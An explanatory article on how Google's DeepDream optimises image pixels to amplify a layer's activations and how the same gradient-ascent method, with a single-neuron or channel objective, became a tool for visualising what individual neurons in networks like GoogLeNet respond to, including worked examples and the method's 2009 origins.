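# From DeepDream to pictures of single neurons: how one optimisation method became a tool for analysing neural networks

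## DeepDream and the parts of an image network

DeepDream is a program that Google released in July 2015. It alters a photograph's pixels a little at a time to make whatever an image-recognition network faintly detects in the photograph more pronounced. After enough steps, a cloud that looks slightly like a bird turns into a detailed bird. Most people knew the program for its odd pictures, but its makers, the Google software engineers Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka and their intern Christopher Olah, wanted to find out what each layer of a network had learned. The same procedure can also produce a picture of what one small part of a network responds to, and researchers have since used such pictures to study how networks compute.

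### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a guess at what it shows, such as "goldfinch" or "umbrella". DeepDream's published code runs on a classifier called GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues presented in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014). They codenamed the design Inception.

GoogLeNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, reported that it contained 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings, and that paid online workers checked the labels. From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly competition on part of the collection, with 1,000 categories and, from 2012, 1,281,167 training images. GoogLeNet won in 2014. Its five best guesses left out the right category for 6.67% of the test images. That figure somewhat overstates the accuracy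 of a single network, because Szegedy and colleagues averaged the output of seven versions over 144 croppings of each picture. By the same measure, a single version with a single cropping missed 10.07% of the images in a separate validation set.

Other designs soon did better than GoogLeNet. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. Researchers still studied GoogLeNet, however. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* uses pictures from it, under its later name Inception V1, to illustrate what networks learn.

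A picture enters GoogLeNet as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. These pass through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those produced by the layer before it. Twenty-two of the layers contain adjustable values, known as weights.

Each layer is made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. It then applies a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(x, 0), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into 0. The result is the neuron's activation. An activation of 0 means, roughly, that the neuron's pattern is absent from the input, and a large activation means that the input matches the pattern well. Every convolution in GoogLeNet has a ReLU after it.

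These layers are called convolutional because they apply the same weights at many positions across the image. A set of weights that responds to one pattern is called a filter. A filter for vertical edges responds to them in the top left corner as well as in the middle. One filter at one position is a neuron, and all the neurons that share a filter form a channel. A layer's activations therefore form a three-dimensional block. Lecture notes from TU Delft (2023) describe this block by its width and height, which give the position in the image, and its depth, which gives the channel.

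The neuron counts below are based on the sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list for GoogLeNet. Each count is the number of positions multiplied by the number of channels.

| Stage of GoogLeNet | Positions | Channels | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 | 802,816 |
| Inception module 3b | 28 × 28 | 480 | 376,320 |
| Inception module 4c | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| Inception module 5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 |

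An Inception module applies convolution filters of three sizes (1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5) in parallel with a pooling step, which summarises neighbouring values, and stacks the resulting channels into one block. People who visualise GoogLeNet often treat the output of a whole module as one layer. For example, DeepDream's code targets the output of module 4c by default.

From the first convolution to module 5b, the grid of positions gets coarser and the number of channels grows. Filters in the first layers respond to edges and simple textures. Those in the middle respond to shapes and components, such as a door or a leaf, and those near the end respond to things as complex as whole buildings. Because these filters come from training rather than from an engineer's design, researchers need a method for finding out what they respond to. The last layer is an exception because each of its 1,000 outputs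 corresponds to one category in the competition. A final function called softmax turns these outputs into probabilities.

### Changing the image and keeping the weights

Training adjusts the network's weights and leaves the training photographs unchanged. The training program feeds labelled photographs through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the right labels. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The program nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error and repeats this many times over the whole training set.

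DeepDream keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) had already described its own image-making method as the training procedure with the roles of image and weights exchanged. Both procedures use backpropagation, since the calculation that runs back to the weights can continue through the first layer to the pixels. Software for running a classifier does not need this last step, which DeepDream's code turns on with an extra setting.

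The calculation gives the gradient of an activation with respect to the image. The gradient contains one number for every colour value of every pixel, and each number measures how fast the activation would rise if that value rose slightly. If a neuron has an activation of 2.00, and raising the red value of one pixel by one unit would bring it to 2.01, the gradient's entry for that red value is about 0.01. An entry is negative if raising its colour value would lower the activation. For GoogLeNet at its usual input size, the gradient has 150,528 entries, and one backward pass through the network computes all of them.

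Gradient ascent uses these numbers to change the picture. If x is the image, a the activation and η (eta) a small step size, then each step is

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

At each step, the program raises the pixel values that would increase the activation if raised, lowers those that would decrease it if raised, and makes the largest changes to the pixels with the most effect. As Simonyan and colleagues point out, a network's response is far from a linear function of its input, so the gradient is accurate only near the current image. The steps therefore have to be small, and the program recalculates the gradient after each one.

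Gradient ascent climbs to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest, so the final picture depends on the starting one. With ReLU, a neuron whose weighted sum is well below zero has an activation of 0, and small changes to the pixels don't alter it, so its gradient is also zero. When the ascent starts from a photograph, only the neurons that already respond to something in it can therefore influence the first step.

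### The "Inceptionism" post

Google made the method public on 18 June 2015 in a blog post, *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). The post opened with the complaint that people understood "surprisingly little" of why some networks work and others do not, and described two ways of using an optimised image to find out more.

One approach was to generate an image of a named class, such as a banana. Mordvintsev and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the pixels towards whatever the network would classify as a banana. This did not work very well until they added a constraint that the image should have statistics like those of natural images, for instance that neighbouring pixels should be correlated. Bananas then appeared in the noise. The result understandably surprised them, because the network had only learned to tell pictures apart, yet its weights held much of the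 information needed to make a picture.

The researchers also saw a practical use for these images in checking what a network had learned. A fork needs a handle and two to four tines, but its size, colour and orientation are irrelevant. A good test score doesn't prove that a network trained on pictures of forks has learned this distinction. An image of what the network responds to as "fork" can help check. When the researchers tried this with dumbbells, every dumbbell in the images had a muscular arm attached. They guessed that the training photographs had never shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. Such a network could label gym photographs correctly while treating the arm as part of the dumbbell.

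The dumbbell picture is probably the post's best evidence that the method is useful for diagnosis, because it revealed a fault that nobody was looking for. But such pictures, one for each category, concern only the network's output and don't show what the layers between input and output do.

The other use, now called DeepDream, did reach those layers. The program runs an ordinary photograph through the network as far as a chosen layer, then changes the photograph so that the layer as a whole responds more strongly. The experimenter names no class. Mordvintsev and colleagues summed up the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!"

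DeepDream works as a feedback loop. Some neurons respond weakly to a cloud because part of its outline resembles a bird. A step of gradient ascent makes that outline slightly more birdlike, so the same neurons respond more strongly, and the next step makes it more birdlike still.

The patterns that appear in the picture depend on the layer. Low layers produced strokes and simple, ornament-like patterns, consistent with filters that respond to edges and their orientation. Higher layers produced complex features and sometimes whole objects. The post includes a few of the hybrids, such as "Pig-Snail" and "Dog-Fish". The starting photograph also affected the result. Towers and pagodas tended to fill horizon lines, rocks and trees became buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. Mordvintsev and colleagues removed this influence by repeatedly feeding the output back in, zooming in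 slightly each time. After enough rounds the original no longer mattered, and they could start from pure noise.

As an analysis tool, a DeepDream picture gives a rough, qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features are. This is roughly what Mordvintsev and colleagues claimed for it.

### Why animals appeared so often

Many of the pictures are full of animals, especially dogs. In *DeepDream*, the historian of science Miller describes an early trial with a picture of a cat, which came out with extra pairs of eyes and dog-like features all over its body.

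Mordvintsev and colleagues attributed this to the network having been trained "mostly" on images of animals. If they meant the standard ImageNet categories, which the published code uses, "mostly" is too strong. In *Bugs in the Data* (2022), Luccioni and Rolnick counted 398 animal classes among the 1,000.

Russakovsky and colleagues report that in 2012 the organisers of the ImageNet competition replaced 90 of its categories with dog breeds to test whether a classifier could separate things that look much alike. This brought the total to 120 breeds, or 12% of all categories. The essay *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) traces the dogs in DeepDream's pictures to this choice.

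Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though, because most of the categories are not animals, and household objects appear in the pictures much less than expected from their number of categories. The essay tentatively suggests that animal features serve many categories at once, since birds all have eyes and beaks, while a saxophone and an umbrella look almost nothing alike. It also seems plausible that telling 120 dog breeds apart takes more filters for fur and muzzles than expected from their 12% share of the categories, but neither idea is backed by a measurement.

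The evidence that the training images are responsible in some way is much firmer, because one can swap them. Google's pictures from pure noise came from a GoogLeNet trained on MIT's collection of photographs of places, and they are full of architecture. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, the notebook that contains DeepDream's code, attributes many of the other pictures in the post to this network too, which may account for some of the pagodas. The essay on dogs also shows output from a network trained on cars, and its structures are quite different again. The method is the same in each case, so the difference has to come from what the network learned.

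### The code release and the public

On 1 July 2015, after questions from programmers and artists, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released the code in *DeepDream* (2015). Anyone who could run the notebook could supply a photograph, choose a layer and set the number of steps, and the three asked people to share their results under the tag #deepdream. About a week later, the digital-art organisation Rhizome wrote of an "artistic renaissance" on social media. An artist's page, *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), mentions the "puppy slugs" the program had become famous for, and chalice-like bowls that appeared after a change of layer. By then, Google's code repository, *deepdream*, described the June post as one about "Neural Network art".

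### From a layer to a neuron

Neither of the two uses in the June post shows what a single neuron in an inner layer responds to. The banana picture targets a single neuron, but it is an output neuron, and the training labels fixed its meaning in advance. DeepDream is applied to inner layers, where nobody knows in advance what the neurons respond to, but it uses all the neurons of a layer together. Module 4c has 100,352 neurons in 512 channels. If a dog's muzzle appears in the picture, a viewer can conclude that something in the layer responds to muzzles, but cannot tell which channel does, or whether it responds to anything else.

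The later article *Feature Visualization* recommends DeepDream's target for understanding a layer as a whole, and a single neuron or channel for understanding individual features. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) makes the same distinction between what individual neurons do and what is merely "interesting to the network". Gradient ascent on the pixels of an image, with the network's weights fixed, produces both kinds of picture.

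## Maximising a whole layer and maximising one neuron

A program that makes DeepDream pictures can also make a picture of a single neuron. The main change is to the objective, the quantity that gradient ascent increases, which one line of code can set. DeepDream's objective covers a whole layer, so the starting photograph largely determines which neurons the program amplifies, whereas a single-unit objective lets the experimenter choose one neuron or channel.

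### One step of DeepDream

*Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* uses Caffe, a software library for running neural networks. For each layer, Caffe stores two arrays of the same shape. The array `data` holds the activations, and `diff` holds the gradient of the objective with respect to those activations. One step of DeepDream goes as follows:

1. The program runs the image through the network as far as the chosen layer and stops there (`net.forward(end=end)`).
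2. It copies the layer's activations into the layer's gradient array (`dst.diff[:] = dst.data`).
3. Backpropagation carries these values back through the earlier layers to the pixels (`net.backward(start=end)`), which gives the gradient for the image.
4. The program multiplies this gradient by a step size and adds it to the image.

The code rescales the gradient before adding it to the image, so that colour values change by an average of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, whichever layer the user chooses. By default, the code takes ten steps at each of four image sizes.

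The forward pass stops at the chosen layer, so a run on module 4c never computes the later layers or the class probabilities. The category labels therefore affect the picture only through the learned weights.

### What DeepDream maximises

The second step of DeepDream looks odd because it copies the activations into the start of the backward pass, where training would put the derivatives of an error. In *Deep Dream*, a set of slides for a machine-learning course, Guerzhoy (2016) calls this a hack and writes that "this is not the gradient at all".

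It is, however, the gradient of a simple quantity. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the chosen layer, take half the sum of the squared activations:

L = ½‖a‖² = ½(a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …)

The derivative of ½aᵢ² with respect to aᵢ is aᵢ, so the gradient of L with respect to the layer is the list of activations, which the code copies. *Visualizing and Understanding*, a set of lecture slides by Li, Johnson and Yeung (2017), treats the procedure as equivalent to maximising the sum of the squared activations.

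The notebook describes its aim as maximising the "L2 norm" of the activations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. *DeepMag* (Chen and McDuff, 2018) describes DeepDream in the same way. With respect to the activations a, the gradient is a/‖a‖ for the norm, a for half the sum of squares and 2a for the full sum, and these all point in the same direction. Since the notebook rescales every step to the same average size, all three would produce the same picture.

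The chain rule gives the effect on the image x:

∂L/∂x = a₁ · ∂a₁/∂x + a₂ · ∂a₂/∂x + a₃ · ∂a₃/∂x + …

Each ∂aᵢ/∂x is the change to the pixels that would raise neuron i fastest. DeepDream multiplies each change by the neuron's current activation and adds up the results. For module 4c at the usual input size, the sum has 100,352 terms. A neuron with an activation of 0 contributes nothing, and one with an activation of 2.0 contributes 20 times as much as one with an activation of 0.1 if their gradients are equally large.

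Guerzhoy describes the idea as "make the rich get richer". He notes that the program can't make all the active neurons more active at once. Neurons share pixels, so a change that raises one neuron's activation can lower another's, and the most active neurons influence the result most.

Some later versions of DeepDream don't square the activations. TensorFlow's current tutorial, which follows the 2015 post by Mordvintsev and colleagues, maximises the mean activation of two layers. The derivative of a mean is the same for every neuron in the layer, so a barely active neuron gets as much weight as a very active one. A neuron whose weighted sum is below zero still has no influence, because its ReLU blocks the gradient. The program therefore still starts from what the network detects in the photograph, and it still produces dreamlike pictures. This suggests that squaring strengthens the effect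 but isn't essential to it.

### Other objectives

The 2015 notebook suggested trying different objectives, for instance by selecting only some activations. *Feature Visualization* lists the main options. In the table, a[i, j, z] is the activation of channel z at position (i, j), and s[k] is the network's score for class k before the softmax.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Values at the start of the backward pass |
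|---|---|---|
| Neuron | a[i, j, z] for one position and one channel | 1 for this neuron, 0 for all others |
| Channel | Mean of a[i, j, z] over all positions | The same positive number at every position in the channel, 0 in all other channels |
| Layer (DeepDream) | Sum of a[i, j, z]² over all positions and channels | Proportional to each neuron's activation |
| Class score | s[k] | 1 for this class, 0 for all others |
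| Class probability | Softmax probability of class k | Positive for this class, negative for all others |

To visualise one neuron with the Caffe notebook, a user would fill `dst.diff` with zeros and put a 1 in that neuron's place. Each step of gradient ascent then adds only η · ∂aᵢ/∂x to the image. The activation no longer multiplies the gradient, so a neuron that responds weakly to the starting image gets the same weight as one that responds strongly.

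The neuron and channel objectives use the same filter but give different pictures. According to *Native Objectives*, the documentation of the visualisation library Lucent, maximising a channel's mean should fill the picture with copies of a pattern, because the same pattern excites the channel anywhere in the image. Maximising one neuron should produce a single copy, in the centre if the user keeps Lucent's default position. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* use the channel objective.

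For classes, the choice between score and probability matters because a class's probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. Softmax computes the probability of class k as p[k] = exp(s[k]) / Σ exp(s[j]), summing over all classes j. The derivative of p[k] is p[k](1 − p[k]) with respect to the class's own score and −p[k]p[j] with respect to the score of another class j. If an image has a probability of 0.01 for "banana" and 0.90 for "lemon", the derivative of the banana probability is 0.0099 with respect to the banana score and −0.0090 with respect to the lemon score. Removing what looks like a lemon therefore raises the banana probability almost as much as adding what looks like a banana.

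*Feature Visualization* reports from experience that maximising the score gives better-looking images. It gives the effect on rival classes as the standard explanation, but adds that optimising through softmax may simply be harder.

### A worked example with two neurons

An image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, is enough to show how the layer objective differs from the single-unit objective. Let the layer have two neurons without ReLUs:

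a₁ = 2x₁ and a₂ = x₂

The image's two pixels start at (0.3, 0.6). Neuron 1's activation, a₁, is twice the first pixel, and neuron 2's activation, a₂, equals the second, so both activations start at 0.6. The layer objective is ½(a₁² + a₂²), and its gradient with respect to the pixels is (2a₁, a₂), initially (1.2, 0.6). With a step size of 0.1 and no rescaling, the image moves to (0.42, 0.66) and the activations to (0.84, 0.66). The gradient is then (1.68, 0.66), so the next step brings the activations to (1.176, 0.726). Neuron 1's activation grows faster, although the two started equal, because a change in its pixel affects it twice as much as the same change in the other pixel affects neuron 2.

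If the image instead starts at (0, 0.6), neuron 1 has an activation of 0, so the layer objective gives it no weight. The first pixel stays at 0 however many steps the program takes, so the result never shows what neuron 1 responds to.

The single-unit objective for neuron 1 is a₁ itself. Its gradient is (2, 0) at every point, so from either starting image, each step adds 0.2 to the first pixel and 0.4 to the activation.

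| Objective | Starting image | Activations at the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | (0.3, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.84, 0.66) | (1.176, 0.726) |
| Layer | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0.66) | (0, 0.726) |
| Neuron 1 | (0.3, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (1.0, 0.6) | (1.4, 0.6) |
| Neuron 1 | (0, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |

With the layer objective, every step multiplies the first pixel by 1.4 and the second by 1.1. This is a case of power iteration, a standard method for finding the input pattern that a matrix amplifies most. If A is the matrix of the layer's weights, so that a = Ax, and I is the identity matrix, a step of DeepDream is

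x ← x + ηAᵀAx = (I + ηAᵀA)x

Repeatedly multiplying by the same matrix makes the pattern it amplifies most grow faster than all the others. After ten steps from (0.3, 0.6), neuron 1's activation is about 17.4 and neuron 2's is about 1.6.

The pattern needs to be only faintly present in the starting image to take over. From (0.005, 0.6), neuron 1 starts with an activation of 0.01, a sixtieth of neuron 2's, and overtakes it at the seventeenth step. The image therefore keeps much of its original character in a short run but loses it in a long one. This fits an observation in *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* that when DeepDream's output was fed back in many times, some patterns came up more often than others, "suggestive of basins of attraction".

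### Where real networks differ

In a real network, ReLUs switch on and off as the pixels change, so each step may multiply the image by a different matrix. Neurons also have constant terms, which the example leaves out. Colour values have limits, so activations can't grow forever.

Different patterns can also dominate in different parts of the picture. A neuron in an early or middle layer depends on only a patch of the image, so a muzzle forming in one corner doesn't directly interfere with an eye forming in another. This is probably one reason a DeepDream picture contains many different creatures rather than one repeated everywhere.

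Gradient ascent on a real network departs from the linear case. *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016) ran it on squared activations from four layers of Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and printed the objective at each step. At the smallest of three image sizes, the objective rose from 0.45 at the first step to 5.69 at the twentieth. Every step changed the pixels by the same average amount. In a linear network, such steps would increase the objective by more each time once one pattern dominated, because the gradient grows with the activations. Here, the gain per step rose from 0.18 to 0.34 and then fell to 0.22. The code doesn't limit the pixel values during the ascent, so the slowdown probably comes from the network.

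The single-unit objective also loses some of its simplicity. Its gradient is no longer constant, and the starting image can matter a good deal. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, demonstrated this with small functions for which the best possible input is an all-white image. Several of these use a leaky ReLU, which shrinks a negative input instead of setting it to 0. One function, for a single pixel x between −1 (black) and 1 (white), is

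f(x) = LReLU(x) + LReLU(−0.2x)

where LReLU multiplies negative inputs by 0.1. For positive x, f(x) is 0.98x, so gradient ascent moves the pixel to white, where f is 0.98. For negative x, f(x) is −0.1x, so gradient ascent moves it to black and stops at a value of only 0.1. The program follows the gradient correctly and still ends up with the opposite of the best image.

Linse and colleagues also found what they call a "race of patterns". With leaky ReLUs, gradient ascent does raise the parts of the input on the negative side, but much more slowly than those on the positive side. If the program stops early, the picture mostly shows the patterns that started on the positive side. The layer objective favours active neurons by design, but a similar bias appears here even though the experimenter has chosen a single output.

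To see how much this matters in a full-size network, Linse and colleagues maximised the class scores of ResNet18, another ImageNet classifier, starting from a grey image with random noise. They compared ordinary gradient ascent with a version that lets some gradient through inactive ReLUs during the backward pass. With no constraint on the image, the mean score after 10 steps was about 40 with the ordinary method and about 50 with theirs. After 500 steps the scores were about 300 and 330, so the ordinary method had stopped well short of the highest achievable score.

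A higher score doesn't guarantee a more informative picture, though. When they let far too much gradient through, something like animal faces appeared in the picture for "poncho". They speculate that a part of ResNet18 that processes faces dominated the result.

### One function for both objectives

In 2016, Mordvintsev published a new notebook for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. A copy posted by izgzhen (2018), in *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, shows how small the change from a layer to a unit is. The notebook defines a function, `render_deepdream`, that takes an objective and a starting image. It first runs

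`render_deepdream(tf.square(T('mixed4c')), img0)`

where `mixed4c` is the output of module 4c and `img0` is a photograph. The function averages the squared activations and performs gradient ascent on the result, which reproduces DeepDream. A little further on, the notebook runs

`render_deepdream(T(layer)[:,:,:,139], img0)`

The photograph and procedure are the same, but the objective is now the mean of channel 139 in a layer inside module 4d. At the usual input size, this reduces the objective from 100,352 neurons to 196, one for each position in a 14 by 14 grid. The notebook calls the result "the flower dream".

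The two runs show that DeepDream's code works for a single channel without any change to the procedure itself. They aren't a controlled comparison of a layer with one of its own channels, because the channel comes from a different layer.

In 2018, Google released Lucid, a library that supports both uses. Google presented it as a tool for visualising neurons that could also make "more artistic DeepDream images". A Lucid tutorial calls it "a kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream".

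### Neurons that start out silent

The name of the layer that contains channel 139 ends in `pre_relu`. The notebook uses the channel's values before the ReLU because, according to a comment in the code, features with negative starting values would otherwise have a gradient of zero.

Let z be a neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU, so that a = max(z, 0). Suppose z = 2x₁ − 1 and the first pixel, x₁, starts at 0.3. Then z is −0.4 and a is 0. A small change in the pixel leaves a at 0, so gradient ascent on a never changes the pixel. But the gradient of z is 2, so gradient ascent on z with a step size of 0.1 raises the pixel from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 0.7. This raises z from −0.4 to 0 and then to 0.4, so the neuron is active after two steps.

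DeepDream doesn't need this change because it is meant to amplify whichever neurons in a layer the image already excites, and an ordinary photograph is bound to excite some. But the starting image may not excite a single chosen channel, especially if the image is noise.

If the layer objective used the values before the ReLU, gradient ascent would push an inactive neuron further from the pattern it detects. The square of −0.4, for example, is 0.16, and making the value more negative increases the square. Chen and McDuff had a related problem with a program that exaggerates small changes in videos, such as the slight colour changes that a pulse causes in the skin. Movements in opposite directions contribute equally to the L2 norm, so the program could amplify a signal with its sign reversed, and they added a correction to prevent this.

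Even when a channel is read before its own ReLU, ReLUs in earlier layers can still block the gradient. For the first 16 steps, the program in *Source code for visual.redirect_relu* therefore replaces the network's ReLU modules with versions that have a modified gradient. By the end of those steps, the chosen neuron has hopefully become active.

### The starting image is a separate choice

Maximising a whole layer and maximising one neuron can each start from a photograph or from random noise, and researchers have run all four combinations. People tend to associate DeepDream with photographs, and pictures of neurons with random noise.

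| | Starting from a photograph | Starting from noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Layer objective** | *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* ran module 4c on a photograph of clouds. Question: what does the layer detect in this photograph, and how complex are its features? | Mordvintsev and colleagues ran a network trained on photographs of places. Question: which patterns does the layer amplify most readily? |
| **Single-unit objective** | The notebook copied by izgzhen ran channel 139 on a photograph. Question: what change to this photograph would excite the channel more? | The same notebook ran channel 139 on a grey image with a little noise. Question: what pattern excites the channel? |

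With the layer objective, the starting image affects which neurons have influence. This is why towers grew from horizons and insects from leaves. Noise contains no horizons or leaves, but it weakly excites many neurons, and the patterns that the layer amplifies most can then dominate. In the two-pixel example, random noise would almost never set the first pixel to exactly 0, so neuron 1 would eventually dominate.

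Maximising a whole layer starting from noise produces a picture of some patterns the layer responds to, but it can miss others. A pattern that grows slowly may never become visible, even if many neurons respond to it, so a pattern's absence from the picture is weak evidence that the layer doesn't respond to it.

With a single-unit objective, the experimenter has already chosen which unit to maximise, so the starting image matters less. Starting from a photograph still makes the result harder to interpret, because a viewer has to separate what the program added from what was already there. If petals appear around a rock, the round shape may come from the rock rather than from the objective. Starting from noise avoids this problem, so it is the more natural choice for finding out what a unit responds to. A photograph is more useful when the question is about that photograph, for example how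 it would have to change for the unit to respond more strongly.

Optimisation can also start from a blank image, as in the slides by Li and colleagues, where a picture of a class begins with every pixel set to zero. In the two-pixel example, this works for the single-unit objective, whose gradient is still (2, 0), but the layer objective gets stuck because both activations are 0. Real networks have constant terms that keep some neurons active even on a blank image, so DeepDream could still start there, but those few neurons would determine how the image changed.

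### Why a layer picture can't identify its neurons

The sum that DeepDream adds to the image at each step doesn't show which neuron contributed what. One channel may have produced a whole muzzle, or several channels may have produced the nose, the fur and the outline separately.

A closer look at the finished picture can't settle this, because layers with quite different neurons can give identical pictures. Take the two neurons from the worked example and replace them with

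b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2

Neuron a₁ depends only on the first pixel and a₂ only on the second, whereas b₁ and b₂ each depend on both. Yet b₁² + b₂² equals a₁² + a₂² for every image. At the starting image (0.3, 0.6), for instance, both sums are 0.72. The layer objective therefore has the same gradient for both pairs at every image, and DeepDream produces the same picture for both at every step. Someone who had only the picture couldn't tell which pair was in the layer.

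An experimenter who also has the network can recover some of this information by running the finished picture through it and recording which channels are most active and roughly where. This doesn't show which feature of a muzzle activates each channel, since the nose, fur and outline are all in the same place.

Maximising a single neuron avoids the problem because the gradient comes from that neuron's activation alone. The program makes each change to the image because the gradient at that step indicates that it will raise this activation. Other neurons may also respond to the finished picture, but the program did not choose the changes to activate them. Google reported using this method to find neurons in the middle of GoogLeNet that detect buttons, patches of cloth and buildings.

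Module 4c has 512 channels, so visualising each one separately takes 512 pictures, while DeepDream covers the whole module in one. *Feature Visualization* has an appendix with pictures of every channel in GoogLeNet.

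## Where neuron visualisation came from

In a March 2018 blog post for Google, Chris Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan described how their team moved from visualising layers to visualising neurons. They wrote that the team's early attempts to visualise networks had led to DeepDream's psychedelic pictures. The team continued that research and in 2017 demonstrated that "those same techniques" could show what individual neurons do, rather than just what is "interesting to the network".

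Researchers in Montreal made pictures of single neurons by gradient ascent in 2009, six years before DeepDream. The post is accurate about Google's own work, but a reader could easily conclude from it that neuron visualisation began as an adaptation of DeepDream.

### Activation maximisation in 2009

Neuroscientists had long asked what a single cell in the brain responds to. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe a 1950s experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly when the cat saw an edge at a particular orientation.

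Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, asked the same question about artificial neurons. It was easy to answer for the first layer, where each neuron has one weight per pixel and a researcher can display the weights as an image. A higher-layer neuron's weights apply to other neurons, so they don't form a picture.

One option was to search the data for the images that excite a neuron most. Erhan and colleagues saw three difficulties with this. It isn't clear how many images to keep, how to work out what they have in common, or which part of each image matters to the neuron. They therefore searched among all possible images, including ones that nobody had photographed, and called the method activation maximisation. In their notation, slightly simplified, the aim is to find

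x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit for the image x, and ‖x‖, the L2 norm of the image's pixel values, must equal a fixed number ρ (rho).

The constraint is necessary even for a unit in the first layer. The unit's response is a weighted sum of the pixels, so without the constraint, doubling every pixel value would double the response, and there would be no best image. Once the norm is fixed, the best image is proportional to the weights. With two pixels, weights of 3 and 4, and ρ = 1, the best image is (0.6, 0.8), which gives a response of 5. In the first layer, activation maximisation therefore reproduces the familiar picture of the weights. It also produces images for units in later layers, where the weights can't be pictured in this way.

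For those higher layers, Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. They started from an image of random pixels, then repeatedly took a step along the gradient and rescaled the image to the average norm of the training images, until the activation barely rose. The activation they maximised was the unit's weighted sum before its final function was applied. Mordvintsev made the same choice in his 2016 notebook to avoid zero gradients.

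### What the first pictures showed

Erhan and colleagues trained two kinds of network without labels. A deep belief network models the probability of its training images and can generate new ones. A stacked denoising autoencoder has layers that learn to restore corrupted input. The training data were 2.5 million distorted images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels.

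They ran the search from nine random starting images for each unit and kept the result with the highest activation. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and the highest activations were similar. This surprised them, because the response of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels and could have had many peaks. They acknowledged that they might have been "consistently lucky".

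They also tested whether each pattern was specific to its unit. They fed each unit's pattern into the network and recorded how strongly the other units responded. Units generally responded most strongly to their own patterns. Before comparing the responses, however, they normalised them to remove the effect of units that respond to many patterns. The test is therefore good evidence that the differences between patterns match differences between units, but weaker evidence that a unit responds to little besides its own pattern.

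Some third-layer units in the networks trained on digits produced shapes like incomplete digits. In the autoencoder trained on natural images, some second- and third-layer units detected corners. The pictures also changed the researchers' opinion of the deep belief network trained on natural images. They might have dismissed it because its first-layer weights looked poor, but the pictures showed recognisable edge and grating detectors in its second layer. So researchers were already using pictures of single units to judge how a network worked, as Google's team later did with GoogLeNet.

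Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximisation with two other methods. The first held one unit of a deep belief network at 1 and generated matching images from the network. These samples looked like whole digits, whereas activation maximisation produced images more like parts of digits, which they thought might describe the unit itself more accurately. The second method, which Lee and colleagues published in 2008, adds up the filters of the layer below, weighted by their connections to the unit. Its images seemed to show only some of what activation maximisation showed, and less sharply. Erhan and colleagues judged the images by eye because no objective measure was available.

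The method already reached a limit on patches of 20 by 20 pixels, where different starting points no longer led to the same image. Erhan and colleagues suspected that digits and very small patches were easy cases, though they expected the method to work on larger images with convolutional networks. GoogLeNet's input has about 350 times as many pixels as a 12 by 12 patch, so in 2009 it was far from obvious that anyone would get readable pictures from a network with such large inputs.

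As far as Erhan and colleagues knew, activation maximisation was new, but the idea may be somewhat older. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), Le and colleagues cite Erhan and colleagues for the numerical search for the input that most activates a neuron, and also cite 2005 work by Berkes and Wiskott.

### Faces, classes and every layer

In a network trained without labels, Le and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to respond to faces. To confirm this, they looked up the 48 test images that activated the neuron most, and separately computed the image with a norm of 1 that would activate it most. Both results suggested that the neuron responded to faces. They used the two methods together because the highest-scoring test images may reflect noise, while the numerical search may stop at a local peak.

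In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method, which they credited to Erhan and colleagues, to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They believed they were the first to do so. Their network had seven layers with weights, and the correct category was missing from its top five guesses for 17.7% of validation images. Because the network was trained on labelled images, they knew which class each output neuron represented, whereas Le and colleagues had needed a separate set of annotated images to find their neurons.

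Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and changed it to maximise one class score. They penalised the image's squared norm rather than holding the norm fixed. They also tried maximising the softmax probability, but this gave less distinct pictures. A single picture often showed several aspects of a class at once.

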